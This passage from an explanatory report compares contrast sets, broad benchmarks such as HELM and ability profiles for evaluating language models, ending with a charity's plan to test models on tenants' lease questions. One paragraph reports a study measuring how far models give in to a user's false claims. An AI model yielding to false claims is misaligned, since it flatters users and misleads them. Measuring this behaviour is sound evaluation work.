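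Their second condition applies beyond translation. A contrast set made from Wikipedia passages may poorly predict how a model reads leases, even if the edits are careful. Taking the pivots from real questions and documents brings the test closer to actual use. Asking the model to answer in its usual way, instead of comparing the probabilities of two sentences, brings it closer still.

Contrast sets also stop showing which of two strong models is better once models get nearly everything in them right. This has already happened with the public part of NoCha. All nine models in the 2026 robustness study scored at least 95% on ordinary IMDb reviews, so the 2020 IMDb contrast set probably reveals little about models that strong. Developers can still use an old set to check whether a new version of a model makes mistakes that earlier versions had stopped making.

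### Combining contrast sets with broad tests

A broad benchmark can include contrast sets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), known as HELM, tested models on a wide range of tasks and reported several measures for each, including accuracy, fairness and robustness. For robustness, it mainly used automatic changes to the inputs that preserve the answer, such as typing errors. It also tested whether models responded to changes that matter, using only the edits that change the answer from the 2020 contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb.

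HELM used contrast sets for only these two tasks because few of its datasets had any. Edits that change the answer take more work to produce than edits that preserve it, so broad benchmarks are likely to test answer-preserving edits much more thoroughly.

Another way to add detail is to replace the single score with a profile of abilities. The 18 demand scales of Zhou and colleagues can produce one by comparing a model's success on items that demand little of an ability with its success on items that demand a lot. The profile shows where the model's performance starts to decline, but not whether it solved the easier items by a shortcut, which a contrast set can reveal.

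The two methods could also support each other. If a designer rates each pivot and its edited version on the same scales and the ratings match, a lower score on the edited version is probably not due to added difficulty. If the edited version is rated as more demanding, the designer can revise that item or report it separately.

Some profiles rest on too little evidence to be reliable. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models and found that the large ones had similar, high scores for reasoning. Their resistance to a user's false claims ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to a perfect 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and one other model. A single average would hide this kind of difference. But the study used only 21 prompts for all the traits it measured, and the only judge was Claude Opus 4.1 itself, so its scores are weak evidence about the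 models, though they illustrate what a profile can look like.

Profiles and averages are also only as reliable as the tests behind them. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round of its reviews, Epoch AI approved one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, and Epoch may not have chosen them at random. Still, anyone who plans to rely on a benchmark should check whether its items test the ability it is meant to measure. One practical way is to take a sample of 50 items and try to make a small edit to each that changes the correct answer and tests the intended ability. If an editor can't find such an edit, the item may not test that ability.

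### Which to use

Broad benchmarks are better than contrast sets for tracking the progress of AI in general or narrowing dozens of models down to three. They cover more subjects, and their rankings are usually reliable when models differ widely in strength. Scores for each subject are more useful than the overall average, especially for work in one field.

Contrast sets are necessary for a claim about a specific ability, such as "this model understands negation". A high score on questions that contain negations can't support that claim by itself, as Model P showed. Contrast sets are also the better choice when one kind of mistake is much more serious than others, or when a developer wants to know whether a new version has fixed a known fault. If nobody can say which details matter for a task yet, reading a sample of the model's ordinary mistakes is a better start than writing a contrast set.

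The housing charity could use both. It would first pick three models by their benchmark scores on reading and legal questions. Each model would then answer 300 real, unedited questions from tenants, and an adviser would mark the answers. If a model got 92% right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is precise enough to estimate how many tenants would get wrong advice.

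Finally, the charity would choose 50 leases and, for each, write one edit that changes the answer by adding or removing an exception. At one to three minutes per edit, this would take less than three hours, plus the time for other people to check the labels. If a model passed 30 of the 50 pairs, the 95% interval for its consistency would run from 46% to 72%. That interval is too wide to rank the model against a similar one, but narrow enough to decide that an adviser should check its answers about any lease with an exception.
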